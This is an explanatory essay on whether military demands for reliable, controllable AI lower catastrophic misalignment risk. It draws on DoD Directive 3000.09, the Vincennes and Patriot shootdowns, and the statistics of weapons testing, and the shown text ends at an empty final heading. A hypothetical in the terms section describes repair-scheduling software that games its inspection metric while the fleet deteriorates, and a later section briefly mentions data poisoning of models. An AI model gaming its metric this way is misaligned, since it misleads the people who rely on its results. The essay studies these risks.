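# Military demands for reliable AI and whether they reduce the risk of catastrophic misalignment

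## The question and the terms it needs

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to steer drones, pick out targets and sort intelligence, and they want it to do what their commanders intend. So they test it, write rules for weapons that choose their own targets, and pay for research into making AI predictable. The most general form of this demand is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which President Trump told the US military and intelligence agencies to adopt only AI that is by design "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

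AI safety researchers have a similar-sounding but different worry. They call a system misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Catastrophic misalignment risk is the chance that a highly capable misaligned system does harm on the scale of a society or of humanity. Does the military's work on reliable AI change that risk? It might lower the risk if methods for making a weapon predictable also help the people who build the most capable models. It might also make little difference, or raise the risk by making armies more willing to hand decisions to AI.

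Military demand for reliable AI comes from ordinary situations like this hypothetical one. A battalion commander receives attack drones whose onboard AI uses a camera to find vehicles. The test team flew them only in clear weather, but the forecast for the morning is fog. Neither the testers nor the manufacturer can say whether a drone will find the enemy's trucks, find nothing, or mistake a farmer's tractor for a truck, so the commander doesn't use the drones.

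In *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a DW reporter watched a Ukrainian crew face a milder version of the problem, with cloud instead of fog and nobody refusing to fly the drone. The crew had chosen the day based on the forecast for wind, rain and cloud, but the sky clouded over anyway, the pilot had trouble navigating, and they aborted the test. On the next deployment they hit a truck, and they credited the better weather. An enemy can also wait for bad weather. According to *Russia turns to an old ally in its war against Ukrainian drones*, Russia timed several large ground assaults in October 2025 to coincide with fog, rain and cloud that made small reconnaissance drones unreliable or impossible to fly.

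Nobody can answer the commander's question by reading the drone's software. In machine learning, developers show a model many examples and correct its errors until it forms its own rule for telling a truck from a tractor. That rule is spread over perhaps hundreds of millions of numbers with no plain meaning. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the result as "unknown performance in untested scenarios".

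### Why a state wants reliable weapons

A state would want that question answered even if nobody had ever thought of misalignment, most plainly because it wants its missions to succeed. Ukraine's security service stopped using the American Altius attack drone in 2024, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. The drones lost their communications under Russian jamming and missed targets, though their maker, Anduril, says they hit a significant number. Distrust can also leave a working function unused. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius as able to carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril said in 2023 that a human operator still made the final decision to attack.

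Unreliable machines also endanger the people near them. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, a second rammed it and vaulted over its deck. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, also reported that the captain of a support boat had gone overboard in a separate test weeks earlier.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires anyone who orders the use of an autonomous weapon or operates one to follow the law of war, and it requires lawyers to review the weapon itself. The directive mainly aims to prevent unintended engagements, which are uses of force that hit people or objects commanders or operators did not mean to attack, or that cause civilian damage beyond what the law and the commander's intent allow. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental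 organisations want a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Their concerns include whether such weapons can comply with the rules of distinction (attack only military targets) and proportionality (no civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain). A commander who cannot predict how a weapon will behave will struggle to show that an attack with it met either rule.

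A state also has reason to fear accidental escalation. If a drone strays over a border or fires on a neutral ship, the government affected sees an attack. It cannot inspect the drone's software and may have very little time to respond, so a malfunction can start a fight that nobody ordered. One of the directive's requirements is directly relevant to this risk. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for further input.

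The military demand for reliability has a limit, which commanders and officials set according to what a mission is worth to them. In defining failure, the Department of Defense says it wants to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, and that this does not mean reaching "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

### Which weapons count as autonomous

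The Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Some of these weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person watches and can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. In a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the target, or a specific group of targets, and the machine does the rest, which may include tracking, timing the shot and homing in.

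A "particular formation of enemy tanks" counts as a specific group, while the set of all tanks of a given model does not. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against one such formation and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. Other governments and campaigners define the term differently, and there is no agreed international definition.

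Classification matters because some autonomous weapons need approval from top Pentagon officials, usually called senior review. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming equipment rather than at people, and non-lethal devices that interfere with equipment without physical force. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not forbid autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

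### Reliable, robust, controllable, steerable

NSPM-11 defines all four words. Reliability is the "ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". A drone that finds trucks on 99 clear days out of 100 is reliable in clear weather, but it may still fail in fog. Performing well in both requires robustness, the ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including circumstances "outside intended operating conditions".

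The other two concern what people can do to the system. Controllability is the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed". The crew that aborted its flight had some controllability. The White House defines steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it will "pursue a given set of objectives".

A system can be fully reliable and still be misaligned. Suppose software schedules repairs for a brigade's trucks. Its developers wanted trucks that run, and they trained it to raise the share of trucks that pass inspection. It learned to predict which trucks the inspectors would pick and to send only those to the workshop. The score is excellent every month and the software meets its written requirement without failure, while the rest of the fleet deteriorates. More reliability would only make the software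 better at predicting which trucks the inspectors will pick.

The drone in the fog is the reverse case, aligned but unreliable. It tries to target enemy trucks, as the commander wants, but fails because it cannot see them.

Steerability comes closest to alignment, since it concerns what a system pursues as well as how well it performs. But it is an ability, and developers can use it badly. The developers of the repair software shaped its behaviour towards the wrong thing without noticing. Controllability lets people correct a system after alignment has failed, provided that somebody spots the problem in time and the correction still works.

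### How a military checks

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, for example that a drone can spot a truck at two kilometres in clear air. Validation means checking that the system suits its real purpose. A drone can pass verification and fail validation because the front line it was bought for is foggy from October to March. Test and evaluation is the military process of trying out a system and judging the results. It has a developmental stage, while engineers can still change the design, and an operational stage, in conditions as close to real use as the testers can manage. The Department of Defense requires both stages for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, in conditions that include an enemy who adapts. It also requires further testing when the software changes. A separate manual, *DoD Manual 5000.101*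 (2024), covers the operational stage for systems that contain AI.

All this should yield assurance, meaning evidence-based grounds for confidence that a system will behave as required in its intended use. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) calls this "justified confidence" in *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024). Confidence is hard to justify because testers can try only a sample of situations and must infer from those how the system will behave in the rest. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because a small change in the input can change the output.

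### Four conditions

For military demand to lower catastrophic misalignment risk, four things have to go right.

The demand has to produce funding and staff, which an order alone does not provide. In NSPM-11, the White House tells agencies to give priority to research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability, but the whole memorandum is "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress has to provide the money. Evidence on this point would be budget lines, the number of people who test AI, and whether they keep their jobs when a programme is rushed.

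The money must also produce knowledge that applies to general-purpose models, above all to frontier models, the most capable of their time. Ten thousand labelled photographs of trucks in fog will improve one kind of drone but teach researchers little about language models. A method for finding out what a neural network has learned without trying every input might help with both. The Pentagon's two 2025 guidebooks for testers point mostly towards the narrower kind of knowledge. The one on autonomous systems excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", and the one on AI-enabled systems leaves the emerging problems of testing generative AI, which writes text or makes images, to future editions. But the money pays for more than test manuals, and research programmes can range more widely.

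Useful knowledge still has to reach the people who build the models, and most of them work for private companies. Economists use the word spillover for a benefit or harm from research that reaches people other than those who paid for it. Secrecy is the obvious obstacle. The White House memorandum calls for standard methods for testing national security AI to be written "at appropriate classification levels" and published "where appropriate", and engineers without a clearance can't read classified methods. But anyone can read the two guidebooks, and the memorandum also orders partnerships with willing companies, including joint research that the companies could not undertake alone. That research is about security, such as stopping rivals from copying a model by training another on its answers. Whether knowledge about a model's goals spreads in the same way is a separate question.

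Finally, wider or faster deployment must not cancel the gain. Drones that stay on the ground have no flight accidents, and flying them more often creates more chances for failure. Suppose better testing and engineering cut failures from one flight in 100 to one in 200, and commanders respond by flying three times as often. The number of failures then rises by 50% on average. Wider use is often the declared purpose of the work. The *Summer Study on Autonomy*, delivered in 2016 by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, set out to solve the problems that stood in the way of "greater operational use of autonomy", partly by building trust. The White House likewise wants national security staff to have frontier models "without delay", and says so in the same document in which it asks for assurance.

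Wider military use of AI does not necessarily cause more harm. For example, a drone that can tell a truck from a tractor may replace artillery that cannot. With frontier models, the number of uses probably matters less than what people let the models do, how closely anyone supervises them, and whether military purchases speed up the development of more capable ones. The right comparison is with a world in which armies still pursue AI but require less reliability. In that world, the same models might have entered service anyway with less testing, or entered service later because nobody trusted them.

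## 1988 to 2012: Accidents with automated weapons and the first US directive

Militaries automated air defence early because a crew may have a minute or less to react to an incoming missile. Computers took over tracking and sorting targets and, in some modes, firing. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser misread correct data from their computer and shot down an airliner. In 2003 a Patriot missile crew trusted incorrect computer output and shot down a British jet. Less than two weeks later, Patriot missiles killed an American pilot. The Pentagon did not issue a policy on autonomy in weapons until 2012.

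### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, where the US Navy was protecting tankers during the Iran–Iraq war. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles that can track many aircraft at once. At 10:17 local time an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas airport, which airlines shared with the Iranian military. The plane's route led towards the ship. In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

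The first mistake concerned the aircraft's transponder, which answers radio queries with a code. Militaries use these codes to identify friend or foe (IFF). The Airbus sent a civilian code throughout the flight, and Aegis recorded no other code from it. But one operator was also using a separate readout that had to be aimed by hand at a given distance. He left it aimed at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew on, and it picked up a military code, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground. The Navy associated that code with Iranian F-14 fighters, so the operator announced an F-14.

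One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Captain Rogers, the ship's commander, raised a hand to acknowledge it. The crew radioed warnings on the military and civilian emergency channels but got no reply. Fogarty thought the airline pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to listen to the civilian channel. Meanwhile, one of the ship's guns had jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other gun at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell off the consoles.

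Rogers had intended to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off. At about 15 miles, the sailor who coordinated information on air tracks began reporting that the aircraft was descending. It was climbing, and his own screen would have shown that. Fogarty suggested that the sailor had confused altitude with distance, which was decreasing. Navy medical officers suggested instead "scenario fulfillment", in which a person already sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new data to fit. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the report on without looking at the readout in front of him. Rogers was watching large displays that could not show altitude in real time. He fired, and two missiles hit the Airbus at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship, killing all 290 people aboard.

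The Pentagon's first public account contained the crew's errors. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the plane as diving outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty's tapes showed that it was inside the corridor and climbing. Several crew members remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The Airbus passed through that altitude as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

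Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He found no negligence and recommended no punishment. The senior officers who reviewed his work disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching and still silent, and he held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. The crew of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft climbing, and their captain judged that it was not a threat. This is some evidence against Crowe's view, but the Sides was not in the gunfight and the Airbus was not heading straight for it.

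Crowe also pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. Even a crew that read every number correctly would have had to guess what type of aircraft was approaching. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### The Patriot shootdowns

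Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it was used to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Before dawn on 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol on the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The crew queried the target's transponder and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

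The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out several causes found by a British board of inquiry. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types in use around the world, and were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them. The board thought they should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft were using, perhaps because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified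 it.

US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. Its investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed those rules among the causes.

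On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. A Patriot battery mistook one for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and decided the missile was heading towards it. Each unit's report made the others more confident. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings and planned no punishment, as The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported. Its public summary did not explain how the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile.

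The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's whole record in the war. It counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas Patriot was defending. The batteries engaged all nine, and none did any damage, which the board called a substantial success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. The board described Patriot's operation as "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software, and judged that this suited a heavy missile attack, which Iraq did not mount.

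The more friendly sorties there are for each enemy missile, the less a crew should trust the system's alarms, even if the software is equally accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that the system mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties it raises about four false alarms along with nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms are friendly aircraft. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles instead, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be false, and a crew that stopped to check each one might be killed before it finished.

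The board recommended giving operators more control over a battery by changing the software, displays and training. It also recommended that the Pentagon give batteries better information about the airspace around them and fix the encrypted form of IFF, which had failed in many training exercises without anyone being determined enough to repair it. These last two recommendations matter because operator control alone is weak protection. The mistake aboard the Vincennes happened with a room full of people making judgements. In the F/A-18 case, the crews of two batteries and a command centre all had a chance to catch the mistake, but they reinforced one another's error. Task & Purpose reported the same kind of mistake in December 2024, when the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg mistook returning F/A-18s for cruise missiles and shot one down.

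### Operators who trusted too little

Seven years later, by contrast, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) concluded that the military was using autonomy too little, partly because operators did not trust unmanned systems to behave as intended. The report dealt mainly with drones and robots, many of which the services had rushed to war without enough training or support. The task force thought that some proven functions, such as automatic take-off and landing, should be used more widely.

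The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) explains that the board used "autonomy" to mean only automating a particular function within programmed limits. The task force also criticised the many Pentagon studies that sorted machines into "levels of autonomy", because they focused on the computer rather than on how it shares work with its operator. That criticism fits the Vincennes, where the crew's understanding of an aircraft differed from what the computer showed.

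The task force asked for new ways to test autonomous systems and for training that would "explicitly build trust" in them. Training people to trust these systems is risky without the new tests. The Patriot crews trusted their software a great deal but had no way to tell when it was in a situation its designers had not planned for.

### What the 2012 directive required

On 21 November 2012 Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Department of Defense issued it to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Its definition of failure would cover the Vincennes and Patriot accidents, though the text mentions neither. A failure is any loss of intended function, or any inability to perform "as intended or designed". The possible causes include human error, poor interaction between people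 and machines, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations.

The directive already used the categories described earlier. It counted "fire and forget" missiles, which find their target after launch, as semi-autonomous if crews used tactics that made it likely the missile would detect only the target they chose. It also required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle not start choosing its own targets if it lost contact with its operator. The directive did not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones or munitions that a person steers by hand.

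The directive's best-known requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The phrase cannot mean that a person must approve each target, because the directive also sets out how to get approval for weapons that choose targets themselves. A commander might exercise judgement earlier, by deciding where and when to launch the weapon and what it may attack.

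Testing has to show that a weapon stays within its commander's time limit and works as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who change their behaviour once they learn how the weapon works. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour that emerges when a complicated system operates in a complicated environment. The weapon must be robust enough that it seldom fails in a way that causes an unintended engagement or lets a hacker or an enemy take control of it.

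Elsewhere the directive refers to loss of control without specifying a cause, which could cover a machine that operators cannot stop even though nobody has hijacked it. The directive's broad definition of failure would also cover a weapon that pursued a goal its designers never intended. So the 2012 text does not exclude misalignment, but it gives testers no method for finding it.

The rules on retesting are more concrete. Any change to the system after its first operational test requires more testing, to make sure that no critical safety feature has got worse. Engineers must also look for new "operating states" and for changes in how the system moves between them. For example, a weapon might have four states: flying out, searching, attacking and aborting. In the original software an abort is final, but an update lets the weapon go back to searching so that it isn't wasted. The update adds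 no new states, but it does add a path from aborting to searching, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing may order a fresh test of the whole weapon. The method depends on engineers being able to list the states and paths, which is much harder when the behaviour comes from a trained neural network.

### One munition goes through the review

The Army might want a loitering munition, a small drone that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. This one would patrol a ten-kilometre square for up to 40 minutes and attack any enemy air-defence radar it recognised, without anyone confirming the target.

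The Army first has to work out whether the munition needs senior review. Under the 2012 rules, small changes in the design or the mission change the answer.

| Version of the munition | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator picks a particular radar on video and the munition homes in on it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The munition finds a radar and attacks it by itself | Autonomous | Yes |
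| The same, but an operator watches and can call off the attack | Human-supervised autonomous | Yes, because it is not defending a base or vehicle |
| Under supervision, it intercepts a sudden drone attack on a base with people in it | Human-supervised autonomous | No, provided it does not select people as targets |
| It finds a radar by itself and jams it without physical force | Autonomous | No |

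The Army wants the version in the second row, so before formal development begins it must get approval from the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They check that the design leaves room for human judgement. The Army says it does, because a commander draws the square, sets the time limit and chooses the types of radar. They also check that the munition will break off when the time is up or ask for instructions, and they look at the safeguards against failure and tampering, the plans for realistic testing, and a preliminary legal review.

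The Army then builds and tests it. The testers play the enemy, switching radars off when the munition approaches and setting out decoys. If the munition dives at a weather radar at a civilian airport, the engineers correct the software and the testers try again.

Before troops can have the munition, the same three offices review it again. This time the officials need evidence, not just plans, that the munition performs reliably in realistic conditions and that the safeguards are in place. They must also see that trained operators can understand its controls, follow its status and switch its functions on and off, and that the training covers its limits. The lawyers complete a full review. A unit that has the semi-autonomous version from the first row also needs specific approval to let it choose its own targets.

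In cases of urgent need, the three officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver that shortens the approval process, though it cannot cover the legal review. Read literally, the directive still requires testing under a waiver, because the general duty to test is in another part of the document. But senior officials no longer have to look at the test results and refuse a weapon that did badly. The directive sets no expiry date for waivers.

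The exemptions matter more for this history because they cover the weapons with the worst public record of unintended engagements. Patriot and Aegis both have automatic modes for defending against sudden or massive attacks, and Breaking Defense notes that the directive exempts such defences from the review, the Pentagon's strictest form of approval. The exemption does not cover selecting people as targets, but that limit would not have saved anyone in 1988 or 2003, when crews thought they were firing at a fighter or a missile. There is a good reason for the exemption, since a ship under attack by dozens of missiles may not survive without automatic fire. The exempt systems must still pass the ordinary tests.

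### No weapon required to undergo it

In 2019, nearly seven years after Carter signed the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The Department of Defense had amended the directive in 2017, but only to update titles and references, so the statement applies to the rules as Carter issued them.

This could mean that no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with enough lethal force to trigger the review, or that one had and the deputy secretary waived the requirement. The first seems more likely, because the exemptions are wide and the review does not apply to laboratory work or field experiments, where the most advanced autonomous projects still were when the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023. Developers may also have avoided designs that needed a review. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American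 Security, a think tank, told Breaking Defense that the old directive required a review without explaining how to get one or whom to ask. A programme manager who did not know how to get a review could avoid needing one by keeping a person in charge of choosing targets.

The second possibility is hard to rule out, because the directive does not require the Pentagon to publish its waivers. When campaigners against autonomous weapons asked in January 2023 how the Pentagon had used the review, officials replied that they could not comment on specific weapons. Nothing in the public record up to then showed that the review had stopped or changed a weapon.

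## 2012 to 2019: How weapons are tested and why learning systems strain the method

No weapon had to go through senior review in these years, so ordinary testing was the main check on autonomous functions in American weapons. The Pentagon had built its test process around aircraft, missiles and vehicles whose behaviour engineers could largely predict before the first trial. They were much less able to predict the behaviour of systems that used machine learning. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets out the current rules for the process, but its main stages are decades old.

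### From requirement to verdict

Suppose the Army wants a drone that finds enemy trucks with a camera and attacks them. Officials first write down what the drone must do in terms testers can measure, such as recognising 95% of trucks at two kilometres in daylight. The programme office then decides which trials will provide evidence for which decisions and records this in a master plan. The manual for such plans is the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024).

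A system can meet its specification and still fail validation. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems gives the hypothetical example of a device that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards only a high detection rate, the developers may build a device that raises too many false alarms for troops to use it.

In developmental testing, engineers from the contractor and the government test the camera, software and airframe separately and then together. They might run the software on recorded video and later fly one drone over a range with parked trucks. Design faults are cheapest to fix at this stage. But specialists operate the drone in conditions they arranged, and good scores for the parts do not guarantee that the weapon will work well. The Center for a New American Security (2025) warned that technical measures of a component or system may not correlate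 directly with operational performance.

In operational testing, ordinary soldiers take over. They fly drones built to the production design, with the training and manuals they would have in a war, while other troops play the enemy by hiding trucks, setting out decoys and jamming radio links. The manufacturer's employees may help only as much as they would on a real deployment. Test agencies can hold smaller assessments with prototypes, but a major weapon needs a full initial operational test before the Pentagon decides on full-rate production. Operational testing is the stage most likely to reveal a problem like the one aboard the Vincennes, where the equipment worked and the crew misread it. It is also slow and expensive. Each mission needs a range, an opposing force and much preparation, so testers can run only a limited number. The opposing force also fights the way intelligence analysts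 expect the enemy to fight.

In the last stage, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, judges the results. Congress created this office in 1983 so that someone outside the programme would do so. The director chooses which programmes to oversee, approves their operational test plans and reports on whether each weapon is effective (it accomplishes its mission) and suitable (troops can operate it and keep it working). Where relevant, the report also covers how well the weapon survives attack and how much damage it does. The director cannot veto production, and the official who makes that decision considers the report but may go ahead despite an unfavourable one. The director's independence protects the evaluation from the programme office's optimism, but it cannot make up for missions that were left out of the tests.

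### What a clean record proves

If the drone flies 300 trials without attacking the wrong thing, its error rate may still be above zero. A drone that makes one mistake in 1,000 attacks would have about a 74% chance of achieving the same record.

To work out how high the drone's true error rate could still be, call it p. The chance of completing n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. Testers commonly look for the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, so they set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this value the 95% upper bound.

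For 300 clean trials the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the Army goes on to use the drones in 10,000 engagements, about 100 errors would still be consistent with the perfect test record. Ruling out smaller error rates quickly takes more trials than anyone can run:

| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 month |
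| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 82 years |

These figures assume the drone makes no mistakes during testing. If it makes one, testers need about 470 trials instead of 300 to support the same 1% bound.

The Patriot shootdowns show why the lower rows matter. Two in about 41,000 coalition sorties is roughly one in 20,000. To show beforehand that the rate was lower than that, testers would have needed about 60,000 friendly flights past a battery without a mistake. (The real rate per flight past a battery was higher, since not every sortie came within range of one.)

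Civilian engineers met the same problem earlier, because they aim for much lower failure rates. Designers of computerised flight controls for airliners have worked to a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Showing this by trials alone would take about three billion flights without a failure. In 1993 the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at such levels. They also rejected two ways around the problem. The first is to project future reliability from the rate at which engineers find and fix faults, but this also requires too much testing. The second is to have several teams write the same program separately, so that the correct versions outvote a faulty one. This helps only if the versions fail independently, and Butler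 and Finelli thought nobody could demonstrate that for failures so rare.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, made a similar argument about driverless cars. Roughly one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving. By the 3/n rule, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. Showing that it is slightly better takes far more miles, because testers then have to tell two similar rates apart. Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The test fleets of the time would have needed decades or centuries to drive that far. They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence.

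Bev Littlewood of City University in London found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest". That is enough for many military purposes. A missile that misses one target in ten may be acceptable, and testers can rule out a worse rate in a few days. But trials cannot establish how often a weapon will make rare and terrible errors, such as firing on an airliner.

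This arithmetic also depends on testers drawing their trials at random from the situations the drone will meet in use. Suppose they fly all 300 trials in clear weather, but 30% of real missions take place in fog. A clean record then puts an upper limit of about 1% on the error rate in clear weather and provides no information about fog. A drone that always picked the wrong vehicle in fog would have passed the same test and would fail in at least 30% of its missions. Trials can also be less independent than they look. If a drone attacks the same ten trucks on the same range 300 times, the testers learn only how it performs against those trucks on that range. Enemy troops also won't present situations at random, because once they discover one that defeats the drone, they will repeat it.

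### What machine learning took away

Engineers could accept a limited number of trials because they had other evidence. An aircraft's behaviour changes smoothly across most of its range of speeds and altitudes, so a few test points support conclusions about the points between them. Engineers also know from physics where the behaviour stops changing smoothly, for example near the speed of sound. With conventional software, they can compare the code with its specification line by line. In the guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense therefore treats AI made of hand-written rules as ordinary software that needs no new test methods.

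In 2012, the year of the first directive, a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Over the rest of the decade, learned models became the obvious way to recognise a truck in a picture, because nobody could write adequate rules for doing so. The lack of rules also makes the models hard to check. Testers can specify the right answer for each photograph, but they have no specification for the steps that lead to it. The Department of Defense also notes in its 2024 manual on operational tests of AI that developers can train twice on the same data and get two different models. Test results for one do not automatically apply to the other.

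Testers also cannot assume that a learned model behaves smoothly between test points. The Department of Defense warns that failures may be scattered throughout the conditions of use instead of lying at the edges, because the model can react sharply to small changes in the input. A drone might recognise a truck at one kilometre and at two but miss it at one and a half. The standard statistical designs for choosing test points assume smoothness, so they tend to make a learned system look more predictable than it is. Testers may also be unable to reproduce a failure, since they cannot recreate the exact image that caused it.

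Testers cannot cover every situation. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense lists some of the conditions that can vary: cloud, sun angle, snow, vegetation, wildlife, pedestrians, friendly vehicles and enemy actions. It estimates that the combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions. Twelve factors with ten settings each produce a trillion combinations. Conventional weapons also meet countless situations, but a human operator usually notices the unusual ones and adjusts. An autonomous weapon has to adjust without an operator, so testers must also evaluate how well it does this.

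An adversary can design inputs to cause errors. From 2013, researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make image classifiers mislabel pictures. On a battlefield, the equivalent might be a pattern painted on a truck roof. An enemy who can tamper with the training data (data poisoning) may be able to plant the weakness in advance. A low average error rate gives little protection against someone searching for the inputs that cause errors. The Department of Defense recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, testers search as an enemy would, using the result of each trial to choose the next. This can reveal a weakness, but if testers find none, they still don't know whether a better search would have found one.

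Finally, a model can change after the test. If developers retrain it to recognise a new type of truck, its answers about the old types may change too, because the training adjusts numbers that the whole model shares. Strictly speaking, the count of clean trials then goes back to zero. Since 2023, before troops receive a weapon that needs senior review, the Department of Defense has required evidence that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This safeguard is sensible, but each quick correction produces a weapon with less test evidence behind it. Systems that keep learning in the field are even harder to test, because the results describe only the system as it was during the test. In a hypothetical example from the Department of Defense, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and afterwards avoids brown surfaces. Testers might barely notice the change until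 somebody sends the vehicle across brown ground.

Technology companies face many of these difficulties too, but their testers often work alongside the people who trained the model. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), an article in a journal for testers, points out that in defence programmes private developers build the system and a government organisation tests it, which makes many methods from machine-learning research inadequate for the Pentagon. For example, testers who cannot get the training data cannot use a method that relies on inspecting it.

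### Remedies and their weak points

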